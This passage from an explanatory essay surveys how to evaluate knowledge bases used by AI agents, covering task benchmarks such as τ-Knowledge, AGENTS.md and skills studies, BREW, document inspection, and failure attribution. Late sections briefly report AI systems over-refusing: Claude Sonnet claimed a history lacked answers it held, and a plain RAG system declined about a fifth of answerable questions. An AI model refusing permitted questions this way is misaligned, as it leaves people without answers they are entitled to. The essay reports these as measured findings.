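The rules are in separate documents, and an agent could correctly answer a question about each rule but still take the steps in the wrong order. If a curator added a page on the order of the steps, the agent probably wouldn't answer those questions any better, but it could do better on the task.

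A page in a knowledge base can also help an agent answer quiz questions but hardly affect whether it completes tasks. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a customer-service test in which the software itself enforces some rules. If the agent tries to charge a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile, it gets an error, so a page explaining that rule would hardly change the outcome of a task.

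### How τ-Knowledge works

Two good customer-service conversations may not share a single sentence, which makes them hard to grade. Yao and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the company's database at the end of the conversation with the one that correct handling would produce. They wrote each task so that only one final state was right, and also checked that the agent's replies contained certain facts, such as the amount of a refund. Grading this way doesn't require a judge model. They acknowledge that the method misses some faults. For example, an agent that returns an item without asking the customer to confirm breaks the policy but can still pass.

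Shi and colleagues replaced the single policy document in the agents' prompt with a knowledge base of 698 documents, about 195,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in all. Some of the documents describe fees and interest rates, and others set out internal procedures. The 97 tasks each require an average of 18.6 documents and 9.5 actions, and some require as many as 33 actions.

The agent starts with 14 tools, such as one for looking up a customer. Another 51 appear only in the documents, under names like "apply_credit_card_account_flag_6147" that nobody could guess. An agent that doesn't find the right page therefore can't take the action.

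In one task, a customer wants to close a credit card because of its annual fee. The relevant document tells the agent to check the account's age and look for open disputes, replacement cards on order and any unpaid balance. The agent finds that the customer owes $75 and arranges the payment. It then checks whether the bank has recorded a reason for closing this account in the past year, and records the customer's reason for this request. Because the customer has had the card for more than two years, the agent should offer to waive the fee for a year.

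A language model plays the customer from a script. In this task, the customer is scripted to accept the waiver if the agent offers it but never to ask for it, so an agent that misses the rule will probably close the card and leave the database in the wrong state. Annotators checked 194 conversations and found only four in which the simulated customer made an error serious enough to prevent success.

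### Measuring reliability with pass^k

An agent may complete a task on Monday and fail the same task on Tuesday. Yao and colleagues therefore proposed pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k"), the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at a task, averaged over tasks. If the agent makes n attempts at each task and c of them succeed, the estimate is

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k),

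where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from c. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts in which every attempt succeeded.

Suppose an agent tries three tasks four times each and succeeds four times on the first, twice on the second and never on the third. Its pass^1 is the ordinary success rate, (1 + 0.5 + 0) / 3 = 0.50. For pass^2, four attempts make six pairs, and only one of the second task's pairs contains two successes, so the result is (1 + 1/6 + 0) / 3 = 0.39. Its pass^4 is 0.33.

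Suppose that with a different version of the documents, the agent succeeds twice on every task. Its average success rate, pass^1, is still 0.50, but pass^2 falls to 0.17 and pass^4 to 0. A company would usually prefer the first version, because it could give the agent the task it always completes and leave the others to people.

Programmers often use a similar-looking measure, pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It makes sense when tests can pick out the working program, but a bank can't close a customer's account four times and keep the best result.

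### Results with and without the right documents

Shi and colleagues tested several models in March 2026. The table gives each model's pass^1 in percent. In the search column, agents explored the documents as files with command-line tools, the best search method for each of these models. In the last column, the prompt contained the gold documents for the task.

| Model | No documents | Search | Gold documents |
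| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.0 | 25.5 | 32.7 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 2.3 | 24.7 | 39.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.3 | 20.6 | 36.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.8 | 15.7 | 33.3 |

The agents could complete almost none of the tasks without the documents. This makes the tasks a useful test of the documents, because a model can't pass on general knowledge alone. The few successes are unsurprising, since two of the tasks only check that the agent doesn't invent information.

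Supplying the gold documents added 15 points for Claude 4.5 Opus but only 7 for GPT-5.2, so the possible gain from making documents easier to find depends a lot on the agent. Even with the right documents, every model failed at least 60% of the tasks. Requiring success on all four attempts at a task lowered the best score (pass^4) to 13.4% with search and 26.8% with gold documents.

Scores have risen quickly since then. Sierra, the company behind the test, reported 37.4% for GPT-5.5, with a pass^4 of 20.6%, in an update to *τ-knowledge*. By the start of December 2026, Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, listed Qwen3.8 Max at 51.3%, Grok 4.6 at 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5% on its *τ³-Banking Benchmark* leaderboard. The new and old scores are not strictly comparable, because Artificial Analysis (2026) switched in August to a version with revised tasks and a corrected grader.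 Still, the best score has about doubled in nine months, and better models probably explain most of the increase.

### Turning it into a test of documents

In its current form, τ-Knowledge compares agents. Its makers wrote and revised the documents to support the tasks. When they added tasks about credit card referrals, for example, they also added pages on referral rules and rewards. Two reviewers then checked that each task's gold documents contained everything needed, so a curator would find few gaps to fill.

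To test documents instead, researchers would change the knowledge base and keep everything else the same, including the agent and the simulated customer. The UK AI Security Institute's version of the banking test has a setting for how the agent accesses the documents, which makes it easy to keep the search method the same. They could then damage the collection by adding outdated copies, giving pages vague titles and removing some pages. A curator would repair it without seeing the tasks, and the researchers would compare the agent's success across the original, damaged and repaired versions.

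The curator would have to leave the bank's actual rules alone. If it changed the waiver rule from two years to one, the agent would give waivers that the bank doesn't allow and would rightly fail the task. But when the bank itself changes a rule, someone has to update the correct final states, just as they would update an outdated answer key.

Agents seem unlikely to do this curation as a by-product of their work. When Shi and colleagues let them write files during tasks, success rates did not change significantly. GPT-5.2 never wrote anything, while Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3 Pro occasionally made notes but didn't reread them.

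### Instruction files for coding agents

Researchers have already run experiments of this kind on coding agents. Many software projects include an AGENTS.md file, a short guide to the code and the project's conventions that agents read before starting work. Researchers can easily test whether the file helps by giving an agent the same task with and without it and checking whether the resulting code passes the tests.

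Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, did this with four combinations of agent and model. They used 300 tasks from popular projects that had no such file, and built 138 more from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written one. Each agent tried each task once per condition. The table compares the results with those from runs without a file.

| File and tasks | Change in success rate | p-value | Change in cost |
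| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generated by a model, 300 tasks | −0.5% | 0.87 | +20% |
| Generated by a model, 138 tasks | −2% | 0.37 | +23% |
| Written by developers, 138 tasks | +2.4% | 0.21 | up to +19% |

None of the changes in success was statistically significant, though the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones (p = 0.038). The files did affect what the agents did. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, the agents used it 1.6 times per task, compared with fewer than 0.01 times otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which raised the cost.

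Most of the generated files contained an overview of the code, but agents with an overview did not reach the relevant files any sooner, presumably because agents can work out the layout by looking. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend including only instructions that the project doesn't already contain, such as unusual conventions. Their tests may undervalue those instructions, because a task score covers only what the grader checks, and code can pass every test while ignoring the project's conventions.

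*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) compared agents given no context file, the whole AGENTS.md in the prompt, or a set of wiki pages they could open when they wanted. Claude Code attempted 15 tasks and Codex 17, three times each per condition. Claude Code passed 53% of the time without context and 56% with either the file or the wiki. Codex passed 59% without context, 57% with the file and 53% with the wiki. These differences are well within what chance could produce.

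Khatri then inspected runs that had failed by only one to four tests. In one, the task required the program to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote the program to retry after a failure instead. This was a poor design choice that no fact in the file would have prevented.

In one project, however, the file included a warning that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. With that warning in its prompt, Claude Code ran the full set 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and finished 23% sooner. This result covers only five tasks, and Khatri treats it as exploratory, but a document could plausibly be useful by saving time even if it doesn't affect success. Khatri also cites an earlier study by Lulla and colleagues in which these files reduced running time and output. Since Gloaguen and colleagues found higher costs, the effect on cost probably depends on whether a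 file saves the agent work or gives it more to do.

### Written skills

Results are much better for *skills*, which are written instructions for a particular kind of task. *SkillsBench* (2026) tests agents with and without skills that people have selected and checked. Across 87 tasks and 18 combinations of agent and model, the skills raised the success rate by an average of 16.6 points, and by 4.1 to 25.7 points for individual combinations. Short procedural skills worked better than exhaustive documentation.

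*SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, gives more detail on an earlier round of the same benchmark, with 7,308 runs. Success rose from 24.3% to 40.6% with skills, but it fell on 16 of 84 tasks, by 39.3 points on one of them. The worst harm came where the model already did well and the skill conflicted with its approach. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, completed 27.7% of tasks with skills, while the larger Claude Opus 4.5 completed 22.0% without them, so a company that pays for every run might get more for its money from better documents than from a bigger model.

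These gains come from an easy setting, where agents already have the right skills. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reran 84 of the tasks under harder conditions. Performance dropped substantially when agents had to decide for themselves which skills to load, and again when irrelevant skills were mixed in. When agents had to search a collection of 34,000 skills that did not include the selected ones, their success rate was close to that of agents with no skills.

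The difference between skills and AGENTS.md files probably depends more on what the agent lacks than on format. A coding agent can read the code, so a summary adds little, but a skill may contain a procedure the agent would not have worked out. For a curator, this suggests recording information that agents can't get elsewhere and making sure they find it.

### BREW

*Improving Language Agents through BREW* (Kirtania, Biyani and colleagues, 2025) turned both of those aims into a reward. The BREW system starts with an empty knowledge base and a few practice tasks. An agent attempts the tasks, and a language model extracts lessons from the successes and failures. Software groups the lessons by topic, and the model writes one document per topic, such as how to export a file in an office program.

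BREW then tries to improve each document by having the model write several new versions and scoring them. The reward for a version d is

R(d) = 0.5 × R_corr(d) + 0.5 × R_ret(d).

R_corr is the agent's average score on evaluation tasks related to the topic. The agent is tested with a knowledge base that contains version d and the best version so far of every other document, so any difference in score between two versions of a document comes from that document, apart from chance. R_ret measures how high the document ranks in the search results. Each task scores 1 if the document comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, 1/3 if third and so on, and R_ret is the average of these scores over the same tasks.

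Suppose the agent completes two of four tasks, and the document comes first, first, second and fourth in the four searches. R_corr is 0.5 and R_ret is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25) / 4 = 0.69, for a reward of 0.59. If a better title puts the document first every time, the reward rises to 0.75 even if the agent completes the same two tasks. The retrieval term thus lets the reward register progress before any task changes from fail to pass.

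BREW can also reward a document for being found when it doesn't help the agent. Because BREW scores a document only on tasks related to its topic, it doesn't directly penalize one that crowds out better documents in other searches.

The search over versions keeps several alternatives open, so one bad rewrite doesn't spoil every later version. BREW also reuses failures. A model generates a task for which the agent's actions would have been right, and the agent then tries that task. About half of the failed attempts became successes this way, and the model could draw positive lessons from them.

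Kirtania and colleagues used 20 or 30 practice tasks per benchmark and tested on hundreds of others. OSWorld consists of computer tasks in ordinary applications, τ²-Bench is a successor to τ-bench, and SpreadsheetBench tests spreadsheet editing. Cognee and Agent-Mem are rival systems that also store an agent's experience. The figures are success rates in percent.

| Test | No stored knowledge | Cognee | Agent-Mem | BREW |
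| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OSWorld (with o3) | 53.3 | 46.7 | 43.8 | 61.7 |
| OSWorld (with GPT-5.2) | 63.0 | 58.6 | 57.3 | 68.3 |
| τ²-Bench | 56.6 | 57.7 | 52.7 | 62.5 |
| SpreadsheetBench | 44.3 | 42.1 | 42.0 | 48.5 |

BREW gained between 4.2 and 8.4 points, while the rival methods did worse than an agent with no stored knowledge in seven of eight comparisons. Agent-Mem had matched BREW at 78.3% on the τ²-Bench practice tasks. Kirtania and colleagues explain that Agent-Mem stores nearly word-for-word records of past attempts, which mislead the agent when a new task differs slightly.

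Scoring the edits also seems to matter. In a version without reused failures, accepting every rewrite gave a SpreadsheetBench score of 43.0%, lower than the score with no documents, while the full search reached 46.8%.

BREW's knowledge bases had at most 30 documents and took about two hours to build. At the same settings, with ten rounds and three new versions of each document per round, a company with 1,000 documents would have 30,000 versions to score, each with several agent runs. BREW gives some evidence that task success can guide a curator, but weaker evidence that a company could afford to run the method on a whole wiki.

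### The costs of task tests

Tasks take a lot of work to write, and mistakes are common. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for the original τ-bench airline test lists known faults in 24 of the 50 tasks, such as wrong answer keys and contradictory policies. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes two larger sets, one with 657 tasks and another with 1,117, both with automatic checks of the final state. But a company that wants to test its own documents needs tasks about its own business and a safe copy of its systems that it can reset after every run.

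With 97 tasks and a success rate near 50%, a single run has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. Khatri's simulations suggest that it takes 120 to 200 tasks to detect a ten-point change reliably, even when both versions of the documents are tested on the same tasks. Khatri also concludes that repeating the tasks barely helps, but in the simulations with 17 tasks and a true effect of 15 points, going from three repeats to ten raised the chance of detecting the effect from 13% to 58%.

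Repeated attempts take money and time, however. In March, one attempt at a τ-Knowledge task with search cost $4.36 with Claude 4.5 Opus and $0.38 with Gemini 3 Flash. Four attempts at all 97 tasks would cost about $1,700 with Opus or $150 with Gemini. GPT-5.2 took 26 minutes per task, so running all those attempts one at a time would take about a week. A curator could do this for a large batch of edits, but not for each of a thousand candidate edits.

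The most serious difficulty for a curator is that each attempt produces a single pass or fail, which depends on many documents. Suppose a task needs 18 documents, and the agent has an independent 95% chance of finding and applying each one correctly. It completes the task 40% of the time (0.95¹⁸). If the curator rewrites one document so that the agent always finds and applies it correctly, the success rate rises only to 42%. If five of the 97 tasks use that document, the total score rises by 0.1 points, which is too little for any practical test to detect. Deleting the document would cut success on those five tasks from 40% to zero and lower the total score by two points.

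Task tests are therefore much better at detecting a missing essential page than a slightly unclear one. A curator can improve the odds of detecting a problem by looking separately at the tasks that need the edited document, which is possible in τ-Knowledge because it lists the gold documents for every task. In 20 attempts at those five tasks, a drop from about eight successes to none would be obvious.

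Partial credit can also help. Shi and colleagues calculate the share of expected actions that the agent took, so an agent that orders two of three replacement cards gets two thirds instead of zero. This measure ignores harmful extra actions, such as an unrequested fraud report, so it is safer to use for diagnosing failures than as the curator's target. The share of gold documents the agent found is a less reliable guide. With command-line search, GPT-5.2 found 46% of them and Claude 4.5 Opus found 62%, yet GPT-5.2 completed slightly more tasks.

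## The case for inspecting the documents themselves

A page on parental leave can give the wrong number of weeks for years without lowering the downstream score, as long as no test question covers it. The mistake still harms the employee who plans a leave around it. Supporters of direct inspection cite cases like this and want someone to check that each page is accurate, complete, up to date, consistent with other pages, not needlessly duplicated and traceable to a source, even if no test covers it. Some pages also exist to answer questions nobody has asked yet, so past queries can't be used to check them.

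Damage can also build up unnoticed in the parts of a collection that a test does cover. Suppose a collection contains 1,000 facts, a curator has spoiled 20 of them, and each of 50 test questions depends on one fact picked at random. On average, one question fails because of the damage, and there is a 36% chance that none does. The next batch of edits can spoil another 20. Pan and Yu (2026), in *Training a Knowledge Base*, warn that a collection can be "slowly ruined while individual answers still look fine".

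People still read the documents. Han Wang (2026), in *Nobody has been in charge for decades*, reports that in August AI agents made 257 million requests to documentation sites hosted by his company, Mintlify, while people loaded 131 million pages. Wang, who sells documentation software and acknowledges that interest, adds that a person may notice an odd figure and ask a colleague, but an agent will repeat it thousands of times. An auditor may want to know who approved a refund rule and when, but an assistant can get full marks for stating the rule even if no document records its origin.

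### What counts as quality

In *Beyond accuracy*, Wang and Strong (1996) asked people who used data at work what quality meant to them. A first survey produced 179 possible attributes, and 355 business-school graduates then rated the importance of 118, ranking "accuracy" and "correct" highest. Wang and Strong combined related attributes and had other people sort the results into groups, which led to 15 dimensions in four categories.

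| Category | Dimensions |
| --- | --- |
| Intrinsic | accuracy, objectivity, believability, reputation |
| Contextual | relevance, timeliness, completeness, appropriate amount, added value |
| Representational | interpretability, ease of understanding, consistent format, conciseness |
| Accessibility | accessibility, security |

Only the first category describes quality that data have "in their own right". Wang and Strong had expected completeness to belong there, but 12 of 18 sorters grouped it with relevance to the task. This is a problem for judging documents without considering their use, because nobody can tell whether a travel policy is complete without knowing what travellers need to do.

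Wang and Strong dropped traceability because the sorters disagreed about where it belonged and the survey respondents had not ranked it highly. Yet one of their examples suggests that it matters. Managers at an investment firm thought their data was perfect because it was accurate. But users wanted to know where the data came from, received some of it too late, and couldn't always tell whether a figure was in dollars, pounds or yen.

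The international standard ISO/IEC 25012 also has 15 characteristics of data quality, which IEC (2008) divides between two points of view, "inherent" and "system dependent". One use of the standard is checking data against legislation (ISO, 2008). It covers structured data, such as database tables, so a company has to adapt it for policies and guides.

### Turning inspection into numbers

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2026), in *LLM Wiki*, describes a wiki that a language model writes from source documents it must never change. The model periodically runs a "lint" step, named after programs that look for likely mistakes in code without running it. It looks for contradictions, claims that newer sources have superseded, pages that no other page links to, important concepts without a page, missing cross-references, and gaps that a web search could fill. Karpathy argues that people abandon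 wikis because the upkeep grows faster than the value, while a model can update 15 files in one pass. Because the sources stay fixed, anyone can check a page against them.

The toy company shows how to count such defects. Suppose its five documents contain 20 facts. The 2023 travel policy has eight, namely the old hotel limit and seven facts about booking flights. The 2025 notice has two, the laptop guide has five, and a copy of the laptop guide saved under another title repeats those five. The start page has only four links, to the travel policy, the notice, the laptop guide and an expenses page that nobody has written. The travel policy and the copied guide are past their review dates. The table shows the counts before any edit, after deleting the travel policy, and after correcting and reviewing it instead.

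| Check | Before | Policy deleted | Policy corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facts that contradict another fact | 2 of 20 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 20 |
| Facts that repeat another fact | 5 of 20 | 5 of 12 | 6 of 20 |
| Documents past their review date | 2 of 5 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 5 |
| Links that lead to the right page | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Distinct correct facts kept | – | 7 of 14 | 14 of 14 |

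Deleting the policy removes the contradiction but loses half of the correct facts. The last row shows that loss even if no test question is about flights. Correcting the policy loses no correct facts but adds a repeated one. The $200 limit is now on two pages, and someone may update only one of them the next time it changes.

An empty collection would have no contradictions, duplicates, overdue pages or broken links. The count of facts kept is the only measure that prevents a curator from improving the others by deleting pages. But it requires a list of correct facts, and someone other than the curator should decide which facts may be removed.

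### Finding contradictions

Comparing every page with every other soon takes a lot of computation, because 1,000 pages make 499,500 pairs. A programmer who replied to Karpathy's note compares only changed pages with the pages linked to them, and admits that this can miss a contradiction between two old pages. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) uses an AI agent to check one fact at a time by searching the rest of Wikipedia for evidence against it.

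Of 700 facts chosen at random from English Wikipedia, the agent flagged 44, and people confirmed that 23 of those contradicted something elsewhere in it. The agent probably missed some, so at least 3.3% of the encyclopedia's facts conflict with another (99% confidence interval: 1.6% to 5.0%). Almost half of the flags were false alarms, so it makes sense for a person to check each one before a curator changes anything. The tool seems useful with that check, since eight experienced editors found 64.7% more inconsistencies with it than with their usual methods in the same amount of time.

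Semnani and colleagues compiled a larger set of inconsistencies, more than half of which were numerical. Many of those were off-by-one differences, often between years. Errors like these are easy to overlook on a single page. But readers can't tell from a contradiction alone which page is right, and two pages that agree can both be wrong, so checking accuracy still requires an outside source.

The same contradictions get into tests. In AmbigQA, a set of questions that should each have one answer in Wikipedia, 4.0% of the examples conflicted with something else in Wikipedia.

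### Measuring what edits destroy

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured the damage from editing without using a list of facts. They asked a model to make a change and then reverse it. For example, it split an accounting ledger into one file per type of expense, then merged the files back in date order. If the model makes no mistakes, the result has the same content as the original. Software written for each of 52 fields compared the two, ignoring harmless differences such as 200 g becoming 0.2 kg.

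After ten such round trips, or 20 edits, the three best models tested had lost 25% of the content on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 97% after two edits and 81% after 20. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 both scored about 91% after two edits, but after 20, GPT 5 scored 48% and Kimi K2.5 scored 64%. A company that checks only a curator's first few edits may therefore learn little about the state of its wiki a year later.

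Laban and colleagues tested these models in April 2026, and newer ones probably do less damage. The edits also restructured whole documents, so the results apply more to a curator that merges and splits pages than to one that corrects a hotel limit.

### Whether cleaner documents give better answers

Supporters of downstream scores reply that a tidy, accurate collection can still be useless. The toy company could fix every defect in the table, and its assistant would still have no answer about gym memberships. The link to a missing expenses page hints at this gap, but it doesn't show that a tenth of staff questions are about gyms.

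At least one study has tested how linting affects answers. In *Retrieval as Reasoning*, Ming, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model build a wiki and checked each batch of new pages for defects. Broken links made up between 29% and 64% of the errors, depending on the collection. Ordinary code repaired the structural faults, and a language model dealt with unsupported facts and contradictions. Switching off this process lowered answer scores by 3.4 to 4.0 points out of 100 on three sets of questions. This is good evidence that inspection can improve answers. However, the process also added lessons from past errors to the instructions for writing later pages, so the test doesn't separate the effect of the repairs from that of better instructions. It also doesn't show which defects mattered most.

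Supporters of downstream evaluation also doubt that rules written for human readers suit language models. Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (*On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG pipelines*, 2026) tested this with 2,391 factual questions and Wikipedia pages. They gave four small models five pages per question, at least one of which contained the answer. They presented the same pages in 14 forms and measured how often each form kept the answer from the page known to contain it. The table gives some results for Qwen 3.5 9B.

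| Form of the pages | Length | Answer survives | Correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 100% | 98.6% | 81.3% |
| Every paragraph reworded | 105% | 99.2% | 81.2% |
| Prose turned into a list of facts | 121% | 98.6% | 79.8% |
| About half of the words removed | 47% | 98.5% | 79.0% |
| Short summary written for the question | 2% | 95.2% | 80.8% |
| Extract chosen by keywords | 4% | 52.8% | 60.7% |
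| No pages at all | – | – | 40.0% |

For three of the four models, the wording, structure and length of a page made little difference to performance as long as the page still contained the answer. The last two forms of the pages were both very short, but one usually kept the answer and the other often lost it. The fourth model, Mistral Nemo, did better with several of the shortened forms than with the originals, and Ross and colleagues could not identify why.

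This result supports both sides. The number of facts kept, which a curator can measure without a reader, appears to predict answers well, while rules about prose style do not. But removing half the words lowered Qwen's accuracy by only about two points, even though it left text that Ross and colleagues call incoherent. A curator that worked only for the downstream score could therefore make the wiki unpleasant for people to read while losing almost none of that score.

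The study is less informative about duplicates and titles. Qwen did equally well with one copy of the right page or five, but in a real search, four extra copies could push other useful pages out of the results. Ross and colleagues could not measure how wording affects the search because they fixed which pages the models received. Each of their questions needed only one page, so they did not test whether structure matters more when an answer combines several.

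Size, another intrinsic property, did not reliably predict usefulness when Heist and colleagues compared knowledge graphs. With YAGO and CaLiGraph, two of the larger graphs, the software sorted items into the right class about 53% of the time when it accepted approximate name matches, compared with 43% for the smaller 2016 DBpedia. When it required exact matches, all three scored between 46% and 48%. Wikidata's lead in recommendations also disappeared once the score included items that the software couldn't match to the graph. Size seems to have helped only where the software could connect the graph's entries to the task, which depends partly on clear labels. Heist and colleagues did not measure the graphs' accuracy or consistency, so their results don't show whether those properties predict usefulness. They present task scores as a supplement to intrinsic measures.

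### What each method can find

Inspection is the only way to find the wrong figure on the parental-leave page, a rule with no recorded source, or a contradiction between pages that the assistant avoids because it happens to fetch the right one. It is also the only way to catch a mistake that appears in both a document and the answer key.

Testing a knowledge base in use reveals other problems that inspection can miss. An inspector who reads a whole page may not notice that the software splits a rule from its exception, or that staff search for "broken computer" while the title refers to "hardware replacement". Checking each page at the fictional bank would not reveal that an agent will close the old accounts before opening the new ones. Both methods can find the outdated hotel limit, and for problems like that, the results of one might predict the results of the other.

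Researchers could measure the overlap by making, say, 60 copies of a company's knowledge base. In each copy they would plant contradictions, outdated figures, duplicates and broken links, and remove some facts, setting the amount of each defect independently at random. They would then run the document checks and a held-out set of real queries on every copy, with the same reader, and estimate how much each defect lowers the score. The estimates would have to predict scores at a second company before anyone relied on them. Planted defects may be easier to spot than natural ones, so they should repeat the comparison on real wikis before and after a clean-up. If contradictions predicted lost answers and duplicates did not, a curator could run the contradiction check after every edit and save the more expensive query tests for large batches.

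## Does the score measure the knowledge base or the model reading it?

Suppose a company switches its assistant to a newer language model in the same month that a curator cleans up the wiki. The downstream score rises from 50% to 67%, but nobody can tell from the score alone which change was responsible. Even when the model stays the same, an answer can be marked wrong because the documents don't contain the information, the search missed a good document, the model misused a document it received, or the grader made a mistake. Right answers are ambiguous too, because the model may have known them without reading anything.

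### What the model already knows

Pan and Yu report that gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered questions in the style of HotpotQA almost perfectly without retrieval. HotpotQA is a popular set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. Deleting the relevant articles would not lower this model's score much, so the score would be nearly useless as a measure of the documents.

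The same kind of question can measure the documents well when a weaker model answers it. When Lu and colleagues tested Gemma 3 12B on HotpotQA, it scored 24% closed-book and 41% with ordinary retrieval. A test set can therefore stop measuring the documents when the company upgrades its model.

Pan and Yu avoided the problem by inventing a population of people, which put the closed-book score near zero. Private company facts, such as those about the fictional bank in τ-Knowledge, have a similar effect. But a company wiki also contains public knowledge, such as how to share a calendar in a common office program, which a model may already know.

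Documents can also make answers worse. Dado, Carmel and Kurland (2026), in *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering*, measured this for each question as

gain = log[(Q_with + ε) / (Q_without + ε)],

where Q is the quality of the answer with or without retrieved passages, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If quality rises from 0.4 to 0.8, the gain is log 2, or about 0.69. With the Falcon3-10B model and passages from Wikipedia, the average gain was positive on all three question sets, but many questions had a gain near zero. On HotpotQA, more than 30% had a negative one. An average can therefore hide a large number of questions on which the documents did harm.

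### Tracing each failure to its cause

A company can separate most of these causes by asking the model each question three times: closed-book, with the knowledge base, and with the gold documents in the prompt. Suppose experts have reviewed 100 staff questions and, for each one, listed the gold documents or noted that none exist.

The model answers 20 questions correctly closed-book and 58 with the knowledge base. Those 58 include only 16 of the original 20, so using the knowledge base gained 42 correct answers and lost 4. Together, the documents and the search add a net 38 correct answers.

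That leaves 42 failures to explain. For 14 of them, the experts found no document with the answer. When the company puts the gold documents in the prompt for the other 28, the model gets 18 right. A person reads the remaining 10 answers and finds that 3 were correct all along.

| Finding | Questions | Likely cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No document contains the answer | 14 | Documents |
| Right once the gold documents are supplied | 18 | Search |
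| Still wrong with the gold documents | 7 | Model |
| Correct, but marked wrong | 3 | Grader |

The table shows where the process broke down, but not always who should fix it. A curator can often repair a search failure with a better title, and may be able to prevent a model failure by stating an exception more clearly. It also helps to check what the search returned for the 18 questions in the second row. If it returned the gold document alongside an outdated one, the curator should probably deal with the outdated one.

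Gold lists are often incomplete, which makes the search look worse than it is. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined questions about long reports and papers, where the same fact may appear in a chart, a sentence and a summary. In one benchmark, the gold list left out a copy of a required fact for 19.5% of the questions. On 46 questions with a copy on another page, counting those copies as correct raised the share of searches with a correct first result by 13 to 24 percentage points. The gold list should therefore include every document that states the fact.

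Other errors make the search look better than it is. *A Unified Evaluation Spine for LLMs and Agentic Systems* (Arora, Avaiya and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the code of several evaluation tools and found that they often calculate average precision, a common measure of search quality, without counting the relevant documents that the search missed. If a question needs two documents and the search returns only one, in first place, a tool with this error reports a perfect 1.0 instead of 0.5.

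### Changing one part at a time

Comparisons between whole systems usually change several parts at once. *MemDelta* (Kuan Wang, 2026) examined this problem in agent memory, the records that an assistant keeps of past conversations and searches later. Wang changed one component at a time and kept the others fixed. The test had 500 questions, each about a history of roughly 50 conversations. The table gives the results with GPT-4o-mini.

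| What the model received | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| The question only | 2.2% |
| Random passages from the history | 3.2% |
| Passages found with MiniLM | 47.2% |
| The whole history | 49.8% |
| Passages found with an OpenAI embedding model | 53.4% |

The results with random passages show that the model reading them needed relevant text, not just more text. MiniLM is a small embedding model, which converts passages into the numbers that the search compares. Replacing it with OpenAI's embedding model raised the score by 6.2 points, with the stored conversations unchanged.

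A change of that size can reverse a conclusion. Mem0 is a memory system that uses a language model to extract facts from conversations before storing them. On 88 questions, it scored 72.7%, while plain search scored 61.4% with MiniLM and 73.9% with the OpenAI embeddings. Whether rewriting the records appears to help therefore depends on which embeddings plain search uses. Mem0 also needed more than 1,000 model calls and about two hours to process each history, while plain search took about a minute. The 88 questions cover only two of the six question types, so Mem0 may still help with the others, such as questions about facts that changed.

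The choice of language model mattered even more. Giving Gemini 2.5 Flash the whole history instead of search results raised its score from 56% to 70%. The same change lowered Claude Sonnet's score from 45% to 14%, because it often replied that the history didn't contain the answer. If an evaluator had tested only one of these models, their conclusion about how to supply the records would have depended on which one they chose.

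The parts to hold fixed in a curator's test therefore include the embedding model and the prompt, as well as the language model. A control with unrelated text of the same length, like the unrelated page the Argonne researchers used, is also useful.

### When the grader is wrong

In *MARO*, Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues (2026) compared two systems that answered 100 questions from the same 245 Korean policy reports. The MARO system uses five language-model agents to plan, search, choose among drafts, write and check an answer, while the other system, plain RAG, calls the model once. A judge model graded correctness from 0 to 2. The comparison used two generators (the models that write the answers) and two versions of the information given to the judge.

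| Generator | What the judge received | MARO's lead | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B | Answer, sources and intermediate steps | +0.060 | −0.080 to +0.200 |
| Qwen3-14B | Answer only | −0.010 | −0.157 to +0.130 |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | Answer, sources and intermediate steps | −0.118 | −0.283 to +0.047 |

In every condition, the judge also had the question, a reference answer and the gold passages. All three intervals include zero, so the experiment doesn't establish that either system is more correct, or that the generator changed which one is better. A single test could easily mislead, since MARO's lead with Qwen was 0.150 in the first of three runs but 0.000 and 0.030 in the next two. MARO's advantage in completeness was more reliable. It was 0.226 when the judge received only the answers, with an interval well above zero, and human graders agreed.

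Khoeurn and colleagues isolated the judge's own error by having it grade the same 100 answers twice, with and without the record of MARO's final checking step. It gave 95 answers the same grade both times and the other five a higher grade with the record. Without the record, the average grade on the answerable questions fell from 1.544 to 1.500, or about 2% of the scale. Many edits to a knowledge base would have a smaller effect. The judge was much worse at recognising when a system had declined to answer, matching human graders in only 45 of 80 cases.

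The judge's mistakes cancel in the comparison if they are the same for both versions of a knowledge base. They may not cancel if the curator's edits make answers longer or more confident but no more accurate. The judge should receive only the question, the reference material and the final answer, and a person should check a sample of the answers whose grades changed.

The plain system also refused to answer about a fifth of the answerable questions. In about half of those refusals, its search had found at least one gold passage, which Khoeurn and colleagues see as a sign that its instructions to refuse were too strict. But the search had found all the gold passages in only one refusal per run, so missing evidence may explain many of the others.

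### Dividing credit among the documents

Once a company knows how much the whole collection contributes, it may want to know which documents deserve the credit. The simplest method is *leave-one-out*, which removes a document d and measures how far the score falls:

LOO(d) = V(K) − V(K without d).

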